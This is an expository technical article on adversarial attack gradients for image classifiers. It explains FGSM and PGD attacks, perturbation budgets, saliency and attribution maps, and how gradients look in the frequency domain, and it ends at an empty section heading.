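# Attack gradients seen by pixel and by frequency, and what they explain about vulnerable image models

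## What are attack gradients, pixels and frequencies?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "panda" or "school bus". Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too faint for a person to notice can make such a program return the wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes the model to give the wrong output. To build one, an attacker needs to know which pixels to brighten or darken. The attack gradient shows this by giving, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

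Researchers lay the numbers in an attack gradient over the image to see where the model is sensitive, or rewrite them as a sum of waves to see whether it is sensitive to broad shapes or fine detail.

### One derivative for every pixel

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. With 8 bits, each number can take 256 values. Programs usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. A common input size for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, is 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers per image.

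A neural network passes those numbers through layers of simple arithmetic and ends with one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In this example, it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog.

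Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, and backpropagation finds the direction of each adjustment by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) writes out the rule for each common layer. A convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, sends derivatives back through a flipped copy of the filter. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, passes derivatives back only where its input was positive. A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, sends the whole derivative to the position that held that value. Training uses only the derivatives for the weights, but continuing the backward pass to the input also gives one derivative per pixel and colour channel.

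That array is an input gradient, and it has the same shape as the image. An input gradient can be taken of any single number the model computes, such as a logit or a loss. An attack gradient, written g below, is the input gradient of the loss that an attacker tries to raise.

For cross-entropy, g is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits. Each weight is the class's probability, with one subtracted for the correct class. For the cat picture above, the weights are −0.33 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, so changing a pixel can raise the loss by lowering the cat logit or by raising the dog or fox logit. When a model gives the correct class nearly all the probability, every weight is close to zero, so the attack gradient shrinks even if the logits' own gradients stay as large as before.

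### How small is a small change?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, suggest that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Changes found this way, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, brought accuracy down to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

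Much of the later work instead fixes a budget for the perturbation, the change that the attack adds, and measures how much damage the attack can do within it. An L2 budget limits the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, while an L-infinity budget limits the size of its largest entry.

L2 length and L-infinity size can rank the same changes in opposite order. Switching one colour value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 length of 1 and an L-infinity size of 1. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives an L2 length of 1.52 but an L-infinity size of only 0.004. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, used typical L-infinity budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Neither budget accurately measures what people notice.

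### The best step under each budget

For a very small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost linearly:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g · δ

Here g · δ is the sum, over all pixels, of the derivative times the change to that pixel. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible within a budget ε.

Under an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the sum at the length of g times the length of δ, and the sum reaches the cap only when δ points the same way as g. The best step therefore follows the gradient itself:

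δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by ε ‖g‖₂

Under an L-infinity budget the pixels do not compete for a shared allowance. Each can move by the full ε, so each should do so, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε sign(g), which raises the loss by ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

If two pixels have derivatives 3 and −4 and the budget ε is 1, the L2 step is (0.6, −0.8), with a first-order gain of 5, and the L-infinity step is (1, −1), with a gain of 7. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, in general, the first-order gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is the sum of absolute values.

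*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the signed step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient and no search. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the L2 counterpart as "Fast Gradient L2".

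### Why imperceptible changes add up

Suppose that a score depends linearly on the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture, and that the derivatives have a mean absolute value of 0.001. No single pixel matters much. A signed step of one brightness level nevertheless raises the score by

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

Suppose the score is the dog logit minus the cat logit and starts at −1. Changing each pixel by one level moves the score more than halfway to zero, and changing each by two levels changes the label. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel. With derivatives of equal size, the score would typically move by about 0.0015, which is smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of the number of inputs.

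Goodfellow and colleagues put this argument in general form. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight m, the score grows by εmn, while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. They predicted that vulnerability would therefore grow in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √n, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples n but only doubles the effect. Their proof covers networks before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but faded when they penalised large gradients more strongly.

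Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, but the evidence is mixed. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and if the claim is right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them on different pieces, with markedly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that average gradient size tracked vulnerability closely and that the linear term dominated in their experiments. Both results can hold, since a path may cross many pieces without its slope changing much overall. The arithmetic above shows that tiny changes can add up, but not that a deep network stays linear over the whole step.

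### Repeated steps and adversarial training

Because the slope does change along the way, a stronger attack takes several short steps and computes a new gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their method. Under an L-infinity budget, with gₜ for the attack gradient at the current image xₜ, each step is

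xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(gₜ))

The number α is the step length. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the ε limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

The same procedure can serve as a defence. In adversarial training, an attack perturbs the training images and the network learns from the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as choosing the weights that minimise the average loss, where each image's loss is the highest that any allowed perturbation can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training with FGSM in 2014, and cut an MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. By 2017, training against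 a single-step attack had known weaknesses, so Mądry and colleagues used PGD. Below, an "adversarially trained model" is one trained on such perturbed images, and a "standard model" is one trained on ordinary images.

### An image as a sum of waves

An image can be described as a list of pixel values or as a list of waves that add up to the picture. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own spacing, direction and strength. Its spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. A wave of frequency 1 makes one half of the picture lighter and the other darker. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest wave alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so it repeats 112 times. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

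The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, finds the strength of each wave by multiplying the image by that wave, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. For one colour channel with M rows and N columns:

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

The indices u and v set the wave's frequency down and across the image. The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine wave, so F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size gives the wave's strength, and its angle gives the position of the crests. The squared size is the power at that frequency.

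A row of four pixels with the values 3, 1, 3, 1 is a constant level of 2 plus a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. The DFT of the row is 8, 0, 4, 0, and dividing by four recovers the 2 and the 1. The inverse transform restores the pixels exactly. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) follows a common convention for drawing the result, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest towards the edges.

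The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, does the same job with cosines alone and therefore gives ordinary real numbers. Maiya and colleagues state it for a row of N pixels:

D(k) = λₖ Σₙ xₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N)

The sum runs from n = 0 to N − 1. The factor λₖ is √(1/N) for k = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise, which keeps the total power the same. For an image, one applies the transform along the rows and then the columns. JPEG does this on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 64 frequencies per block. An input gradient has the same shape as the image, so either transform also works on it.

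Photographs usually have more power at low frequencies than at high ones. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives the example of an image with large structures such as tree trunks and little leaf detail, which has its power at low frequencies. More detail moves power towards the high frequencies. Averaged over many photographs, power falls roughly as 1 divided by the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the power. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces this finding back to 1987 and reports one explanation, that natural images are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured an exponent close to 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies.

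Individual pictures differ from the average. *Nature in motion* puts the typical exponent for amplitude, the square root of power, between 0.8 and 1.6, which corresponds to 1.6 to 3.2 for power.

The concentration at low frequencies is easy to overstate because it describes the power of each single wave, and there are far more fine waves than broad ones. If a wave's power is exactly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, the waves between 56 and 112 cycles together hold about as much power as those between 1 and 2 cycles.

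Yin and colleagues use "high frequency" and "low frequency" as terms relative to natural images. Random pixel noise has equal power at every frequency on average, so compared with a photograph, it is weak in the broad shapes and strong in the fine detail.

### The gradient, the perturbation and the attribution map

Researchers used input gradients before the attacks were developed. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term to the training loss that kept the output from changing much when the input changed slightly. They called the method double backpropagation. They wanted to improve recognition of new characters and did not consider attackers.

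*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) later used the idea as a defence, penalising the squared L2 length of the cross-entropy's input gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then connected gradient penalties with adversarial training. For small attack budgets, training on a mix of clean images and FGSM examples amounts to penalising the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and using L2 attacks instead amounts to penalising its L2 length.

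In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues published a paper that used derivatives with respect to the image to break classifiers, and Simonyan and colleagues published one that used them to interpret classifiers. The computations are so similar that their results are easy to confuse.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel at one particular image, and the perturbation is the change an attack makes to that image. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it changes a pixel with a derivative of 0.01 by the same amount as one with a derivative of 0.00001. PGD adds up steps from several gradients, each computed at a different point, so its perturbation can point in a very different direction from the first gradient. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which means that a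 small step in the same direction from that image would have lowered the loss.

An attribution map is meant to show how much each pixel counted towards a prediction. Simonyan and colleagues built theirs, the saliency map, from the gradient of a class's logit, dropping the signs and keeping the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. In the same paper, they also generated artificial images typical of a class. They used the logit for this rather than the softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. An attack gradient includes the effect of the other classes' scores by design.

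Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by pointing to a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight indicates its importance. That reading has limits even in a linear model, because a pixel adds its weight times its value to the score, so a black pixel, with value 0, adds nothing however large its weight. If the weight is large, brightening the pixel would still change the score a great deal, so the score is sensitive to the pixel even though the present prediction does not rely on it. A map of derivatives marks this pixel as strongly as a bright pixel with the same weight.

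## How is an attack gradient drawn over an image?

The attack gradient of an ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Many are negative, and the largest can be thousands of times the smallest. A greyscale map shows only one shade per pixel, so whoever draws it must decide what to keep. Those decisions affect which pixels look bright, so two maps of the same picture and model can differ just because they were drawn differently.

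### Which number to differentiate

Many maps show the gradient of the correct class's logit instead of the gradient of the loss. Others show the gradient of a margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the logit of one rival class. The model's prediction changes when a margin falls below zero.

Write pₖ for the probability of class k, ∇zₖ for the input gradient of its logit, and y for the correct class. The cross-entropy gradient then regroups into margins:

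g = Σ pₖ (∇zₖ − ∇z_y), summed over every class k except y

For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, g is 0.24 times the dog-minus-cat gradient plus 0.09 times the fox-minus-cat gradient. A loss map is therefore a weighted sum of margin maps, with the most weight on the most probable wrong classes. With only two classes, the loss and the margin give the same map apart from sign and scale.

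The logit map can look quite different from the margin map. Suppose that brightening a patch of fur raises the cat logit and the dog logit at the same rate. The patch is bright on the cat-logit map but black on the cat-versus-dog margin map, and an attacker who wants the label "dog" gains nothing by changing it. A positive derivative of the cat logit means that brightening the pixel supports "cat", while a positive derivative of the loss means that brightening it makes the prediction worse.

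### Signed, absolute or squared values

Only a signed map shows which way to change each pixel. It needs a two-sided colour scale, for example blue for negative, white for zero and red for positive. Absolute values fit on a scale from black to white and show only where the model is sensitive. Squaring ranks the pixels in the same order as absolute values but increases the contrast, so derivatives of 1 and 10 become 1 and 100.

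Absolute and squared derivatives also correspond to different attack budgets. Under an L-infinity budget, each pixel value contributes to the first-order rise in loss in proportion to its absolute derivative. Under an L2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient, so each pixel value contributes in proportion to its squared derivative. For two derivatives of 3 and −4, the shares are 43% and 57% under L-infinity, and 36% and 64% under L2.

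### From three colour channels to one shade

Suppose pixel A has derivatives of 2, −2 and 0 for red, green and blue, and pixel B has 1, 1 and 1.

| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B | Brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum absolute value | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | B |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 3 | A |
| L2 length | 2.83 | 1.73 | A |

The mean measures sensitivity to a change in grey level. If all three channels of A rise together, the effects of red and green cancel and the loss does not change. An attacker who can change the channels separately would make A redder and less green, but the mean does not show this option.

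The maximum, which Simonyan and colleagues used, can also misrank pixels. It ranks a pixel with derivatives 2, 0 and 0 above B, although an L-infinity attack gains 2ε from that pixel and 3ε from B. The sum of absolute values ranks pixels by how much this attack gains from them. Another option is to skip the reduction and print the three derivatives as a colour, with mid-grey for zero, which makes A rose and B pale grey.

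### Clipping, rescaling and the lost size

If the largest value sets the top of the brightness scale, a single extreme pixel can turn the rest of the map black. Clipping prevents this. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) raises every value below an image's 80th percentile to that percentile, lowers every value above the 99th percentile to the 99th, and then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. On a 224-by-224 map, this makes about 40,000 pixels black, 500 white, and 9,500 shades in between. A map of pure noise would be divided in the same proportions. The dark background in such a picture therefore comes partly from the clipping, and is weak evidence that the model ignores the background.

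Rescaling each image separately also removes the gradient's norm, on which the rise in loss under attack depends. The rescaled maps can therefore be used to compare the gradients' patterns but not the models' vulnerability. For example, two models' gradients could have the same pattern but mean absolute derivatives of 0.001 and 0.00001. Their rescaled maps would be identical, yet a signed step of one brightness level would raise the loss by about 0.59 in the first model and 0.006 in the second, to first order.

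Printing the norm beside each map, or drawing all the maps on one scale, shows the gradient's size. Neither is enough for a loss gradient, because it also shrinks when the model is confident. A margin gradient avoids this problem. Dividing the margin by the sum of its gradient's absolute values gives a first-order estimate of the L-infinity change that would bring the margin to zero. If the margin is 1 and the mean absolute derivative is 0.001, the absolute derivatives sum to 150.5, and the estimate is 1/150.5, or about 1.7 brightness levels.

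### One image or many

Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps even for a single photograph, computing one for each sub-image they made by cropping and mirroring it.

Averaging over different photographs shows where the model tends to be sensitive, but objects in different places blur together. The result also depends on whether each image is rescaled before averaging. Suppose that one image has absolute derivatives of 10 and 0 at two positions, and another has 0 and 1. Averaging the raw values gives 5 and 0.5, so the first image dominates the map. Rescaling each image to a maximum of 1 first gives 0.5 at both positions. Signed derivatives, unlike absolute ones, can cancel in the average, but the signed average is the best L2 direction for one small perturbation that an attacker adds to all the images.

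### Signs, products and sums of gradients

Several other pictures go under the name of "gradient map", and not all of them describe an attack.

A sign map is the FGSM perturbation, which is the best small step under an L-infinity budget. If no derivative is exactly zero, every pixel takes one of eight colours at full strength, so the map is a poor way to see where the gradient is large.

The accumulated PGD perturbation varies in strength, and its brightness on the map mostly reflects how steady the derivative's sign was along the path, and hardly the derivative's size. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a channel whose derivative keeps its sign reaches the limit in four steps. If the sign flips at every step, the channel is back where it started after ten steps. Adding the whole perturbation to the image reproduces the attack, but a much smaller step in the same direction may not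 raise the loss at all.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear model with no constant term, the products add up to the score, so the map shows how much each pixel contributes to the score rather than how sensitive the score is to that pixel. It leaves out black pixels, whose value is 0, even though an attacker could brighten them. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a small step along the products raises the loss, but by less than an equally long step along g. Many networks first subtract an average colour, which makes dark pixels negative. If the products use those values, some of them change sign, and the step can lower the loss.

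A related way to display the gradient is to multiply the finished heat map by the photograph. Pan and colleagues show both versions. The object is easier to recognise in the product, but this is partly because the photograph adds its own edges.

**SmoothGrad**, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + noise)

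The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) says that SmoothGrad's averaging reduces the "shattered gradient" problem, in which derivatives change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. The average of the gradients is also the gradient of the average, so SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a blurred version of f, which is f averaged over the noisy copies. If f is the loss, the signed result is still an attack direction for the blurred loss. It may work better than g over a long step, but no direction works better than g for a tiny step at the original image.

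SquareGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, averages squared gradients, so positive and negative values no longer cancel. Suppose that a pixel's derivative is 3, −2, 4 and −1 in four noisy copies of the image, and that another pixel's is 1 in all four. SmoothGrad gives both pixels 1, while SquareGrad gives the unstable pixel 7.5 and the steady one 1.

**Integrated Gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages along a path. It starts from a baseline image x′, often all black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x:

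IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

In practice, a program samples the line at a number of points, and using more points gives a closer result but takes more computation. The values add up to f(x) − f(x′), according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which also lists two axioms behind the method. If the image and the baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a non-zero value. The map must also be the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

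A plain gradient can break the first of these axioms. If a score rises with slope 1 until its single input reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, even though the input produced the score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 multiplies the distance from the baseline, 2, by the average slope over that distance, 0.5, and gets 1, the full score.

The function f can also be a loss with the label held fixed, as *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) points out. Even then the map is not an attack gradient, because it divides among the pixels the difference in f between the image and a chosen baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline gets zero. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the dark body of an elephant photographed in shadow hardly appears in the map when the baseline is black. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*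 (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reasonable black, white, blurred and random baselines highlighted entirely different regions of one image.

Some researchers have used Integrated Gradients to build attacks anyway. *IWA* (2021) compares it with the plain gradient on a handwritten 4, finds that Integrated Gradients shows more detail at the edges, and infers that it should produce better adversarial examples. This inference is weak, because a clearer picture doesn't mean that following it increases the loss faster. Any advantage would have to come from long steps, over which the local gradient is no longer accurate.

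### Attribution maps built from adversarial steps

The traffic also runs the other way. Rahnama and Tseng (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, ranked input features by how an attack on the network behaves. Pan and colleagues used an attack to get rid of the baseline. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), starts at the photograph and picks a false class. It takes signed steps that raise the false class's output until the model predicts that class or the steps run out. At each step, pixel i receives a credit:

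creditᵢ = −(∂f_true/∂xᵢ) × (change to xᵢ)

If a pixel gets brighter by 0.05 and the derivative of the true class's output with respect to that pixel is −0.2, the pixel's credit is 0.01. The credits add up to approximately the total fall in the true class's output. AGI repeats the procedure for a random sample of false classes, 20 in the ImageNet experiments, and adds the maps together. The choice of false class can change which parts of the image are marked. For one photograph of a koala, the map marked only the animal when the false class was "toilet tissue", but also marked the tree trunk when it was "polecat".

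*AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raises the loss for the original label without targeting a particular false class. It uses ideas from transferable attacks, whose adversarial examples also fool models other than the one that produced them. At each of ten steps, it makes 20 variants of the current image by adding pixel noise, taking the DCT, multiplying the coefficients by random factors and transforming back. It averages the loss gradient over the variants, moves the image along the sign of that average, and adds the product of this step and the average gradient to the map.

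Because a number times its own sign is its absolute value, an AttEXplore map is the step size times the sum, over all steps, of the absolute values of the averaged attack gradients. It is close to the absolute-value map described earlier, but it averages over noise and uses several points along an attack path. It shows where the loss was sensitive along that path, but a reader cannot recover the attack from it because the signs are gone. AGI's credits do have signs, but a sign shows only whether a pixel's change lowered the true class's output, not whether the pixel became brighter or darker.

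FAMPE, a frequency-aware method by Yavari and colleagues, follows AttEXplore's steps but makes the image variants differently. It uses the DFT to split each image's spectrum at the radius that encloses 90% of the power, excluding the constant level. It then multiplies the low and high bands by separate random factors, with weights α and 1 − α. These weights scale the image content as well as the noise. At α = 0.1, the low band of each variant shrinks to about a tenth of its strength, so the gradients come from pictures with most of their broad shapes removed. This takes the map further from the attack gradient at the original image.

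### Scoring the maps

All three papers rely on two tests. The insertion test starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order from the highest attribution to the lowest, and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. A high score is good. The deletion test removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and a low score is good. Each paper used 1,000 ImageNet images per model, and all three included a version of the Inception-v3 network, on which the insertion scores were:

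| Method | Pan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Yavari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.227 | 0.199 |
| Plain saliency map | 0.537 | 0.397 | – |
| AGI | 0.561 | 0.424 | 0.384 |
| AttEXplore | – | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| FAMPE, one α per model | – | – | 0.531 |

AGI's insertion lead over plain saliency is small on Inception-v3 but wider on ResNet-152, where it scored 0.503 against 0.407. With one false class instead of 20, AGI scored 0.408 on Inception-v3, well below saliency. AGI also did worse than both saliency and Integrated Gradients on deletion. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which halves AGI's lead over saliency on Inception-v3 from 0.024 to 0.012.

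AttEXplore beat AGI on both tests for all three convolutional networks in the main comparison. On VGG-16, however, its insertion score was 0.319, barely above the 0.317 of Grad-CAM, an older method that uses gradients only from the network's last layers. SmoothGrad had lower deletion scores than AttEXplore on all three networks.

FAMPE raised insertion scores over AttEXplore's by 15.4% on MaxViT-T, a vision transformer, and by 3.7% to 5.5% on three other models, with no gain on Inception-v3. Yavari and colleagues chose the best α for each model on the same 1,000 images that they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the result, though neighbouring values of α also beat AttEXplore on the four models that improved. Choosing α separately for each image with a short insertion test raised the scores on all five models, but this tunes the method on a version of the test used to score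 it. They therefore also checked the maps against hand-drawn boxes around the objects. With one α per model, FAMPE did significantly better than AttEXplore in three of ten comparisons and worse in two.

The columns of the table cannot be compared with one another. Yavari and colleagues note that the scores depend on the sample of images, the blank starting image, the number of pixels per step and the preprocessing, none of which the field has standardised. Relative speed also varies between papers. AttEXplore ran about 54 times as fast as AGI in its own paper, but under four times as fast in the paper by Yavari and colleagues. The same caution applies to the 38.21% average improvement that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim for a later method of this family in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution*.

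Insertion and deletion tests have a more basic limit for studying attacks, because they replace whole pixels, while an adversarial perturbation changes many pixels by a few brightness levels. A good insertion score therefore does not show that a map locates vulnerability. Pan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both play down the deletion test because removing pixels can itself act as an attack. This objection is fair if the aim is to explain a prediction, but much weaker if the aim is to find where the model is vulnerable.

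### What a caption must state

To redraw a map, a reader needs the model and its weights, the image and its size, the quantity differentiated, the units, and every step that turns the gradient array into a picture. A derivative per brightness level is 255 times smaller than one on the 0-to-1 scale. ImageNet models also usually divide each channel by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so gradients taken before and after the division differ by a factor of about 4.4. Papers can disagree on the scale of a method's settings. Zhu and colleagues give AttEXplore's two noise settings as 16 and 48/255, while Yavari and colleagues, who rebuilt the method from its equations, give them as 16/255 and 48.

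A sufficient caption for a single gradient, with invented numbers, might read:

> This map shows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, "cat" (probability 0.67), with respect to pixel values from 0 to 1, before normalisation. The model is a ResNet-50 loaded from a named weights file, and the input is one 224 × 224 image. Each pixel's brightness shows its absolute derivatives summed over the three channels. Black is zero, and white is the image's 99th percentile (0.012) and above. The absolute derivatives for the whole image sum to 150.5.

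Other kinds of map need further entries. A PGD map needs the budget, step size, number of steps and starting point. SmoothGrad needs the noise level and the number of noisy copies, and Integrated Gradients needs the baseline and the number of points on the path. A map built from adversarial steps needs the attack's settings, the stopping rule, any target classes and the random seed. An average over images needs the number of images, how the author selected them, and whether rescaling came before or after averaging.

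## How is an attack gradient drawn by frequency?

A pixel map shows each derivative separately, but an attack changes all the pixels together. Suppose the derivatives in a patch of sky are equal in size. If they are all positive, brightening the whole patch raises the loss. If they alternate between positive and negative, brightening the patch does almost nothing, but adding a fine chequered pattern raises the loss as much as brightening did in the first case. A frequency map distinguishes the two cases by showing, for each wave in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that wave became slightly stronger. It needs no second backward pass, because the pixel gradient already contains the information.

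### From pixel derivatives to wave derivatives

Write the image as one long list of pixel values, x, and its wave coefficients as another list, z. The inverse transform rebuilds the pixels from the coefficients, x = Az, and each column of the matrix A is one wave drawn in pixels. Raising the coefficient zₖ a little adds a little of wave k to the picture, so pixel n changes by Aₙₖ times that amount. The chain rule multiplies each pixel's change by its derivative and adds up the products:

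∂L/∂zₖ = Σₙ gₙ Aₙₖ, or for all the coefficients at once, ∂L/∂z = Aᵀg

The DFT's waves are complex, so there the transpose Aᵀ becomes the conjugate transpose, A*. A transform is unitary if A* is also the inverse of A. Since A rebuilds pixels from coefficients, its inverse is the forward transform, and so for a unitary transform

∂L/∂z = A*g = A⁻¹g = the transform of g

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) calls this the basis trick and proves that it holds only for unitary transforms. In a unitary transform, every wave has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The forward transform then multiplies g by each wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products, which is the same calculation the chain rule gives.

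Applying the transform to the pixel gradient can give the wrong derivatives if the transform is not orthonormal. For example, two pixels can be described by the value of the first and the step from the first to the second. Raising the first number while holding the step fixed raises both pixels, and raising the step raises only the second. If the pixel gradient is (3, −1), the derivatives with respect to these two numbers are therefore 3 + (−1) = 2 and −1. Applying the transform to the gradient gives 3 and −1 − 3 = −4, which are wrong in both size and proportion.

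The DFT formula given earlier is not unitary either, because it lacks a division by √(MN). This makes the transformed gradient of a 224-by-224 channel 50,176 times too large, but the factor is the same at every frequency, so the pattern does not change. The DCT with its factors λₖ is already unitary.

A unitary transform also preserves L2 length, since the squared length of x is x*x = z*A*Az = z*z. An L2 budget is therefore the same in pixels and in waves, and a band with 30% of the gradient's power accounts for 30% of the first-order rise in loss under the best L2 step.

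An L-infinity limit on pixels does not carry over to frequency coefficients. In a row of four pixels, raising one pixel by 0.1 gives four coefficients of size 0.05, while raising all four by 0.1 gives one nonzero coefficient of size 0.2. Both changes exactly reach a pixel limit of 0.1, and no limit on individual coefficients is equivalent to that pixel limit.

### What taking signs does to the spectrum

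The gradient (3, −1, 3, −1) over a row of four pixels is a constant level of 1 plus a wave that alternates between +2 and −2. Its unitary DFT is (2, 0, 4, 0), and squaring these values gives a power of 4 at zero frequency and 16 at the highest frequency. The total power of 20 equals the sum of the squared derivatives, 9 + 1 + 9 + 1.

An L2 step of length 0.1 follows the gradient, so it has the same spectrum, with 20% of its power at zero frequency and 80% at the highest. It raises the loss by 0.1 × √20 = 0.447. The L-infinity step with a limit of 0.1 is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.8. All of its power is at the highest frequency, because taking the signs of the gradient removes the constant level, even though the loss responds to it. The L-infinity step raises the loss more only because it is longer. Its L2 length is 0.2, and an L2 step of that length would raise the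 loss by 0.894.

Taking the sign of each gradient value can also add frequencies that the gradient lacks. If the gradient is a sine wave with many pixels per cycle, its signs form a square wave. About 81% of the square wave's power is at the original frequency, 9% is at three times that frequency, 3% is at five times, and the rest is at higher frequencies.

These two effects bear on a claim by Maiya and colleagues. They mapped the DCT of "perturbation gradients", the derivatives of the model's largest logit with respect to the perturbation. Because the model receives x + δ, these are simply the input gradient at the attacked image. Maiya and colleagues cite the chain rule to state that the transform of this gradient is proportional to the transform of the perturbation, but the chain rule doesn't imply this. The two are proportional for a single L2 step along the gradient of the same quantity.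 Their attack was L-infinity PGD, which adds up steps from several points and takes the sign of the gradient of the loss, not of the largest logit. In the four-pixel row, the gradient has a quarter as much power at zero frequency as at the highest frequency, while the sign step has none at zero frequency. When they define a different attack, Maiya and colleagues note that the sign operation moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies.

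For real networks, the difference may be small. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, computed perturbation spectra for eleven ImageNet networks, most of which they had trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. The spectra were highly consistent across L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and FGSM. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of L2 PGD perturbations resembled those of the gradients. So a perturbation spectrum can be a fair substitute for a gradient spectrum, but only measuring the specific model can confirm this.

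### Layout, brightness and averaging

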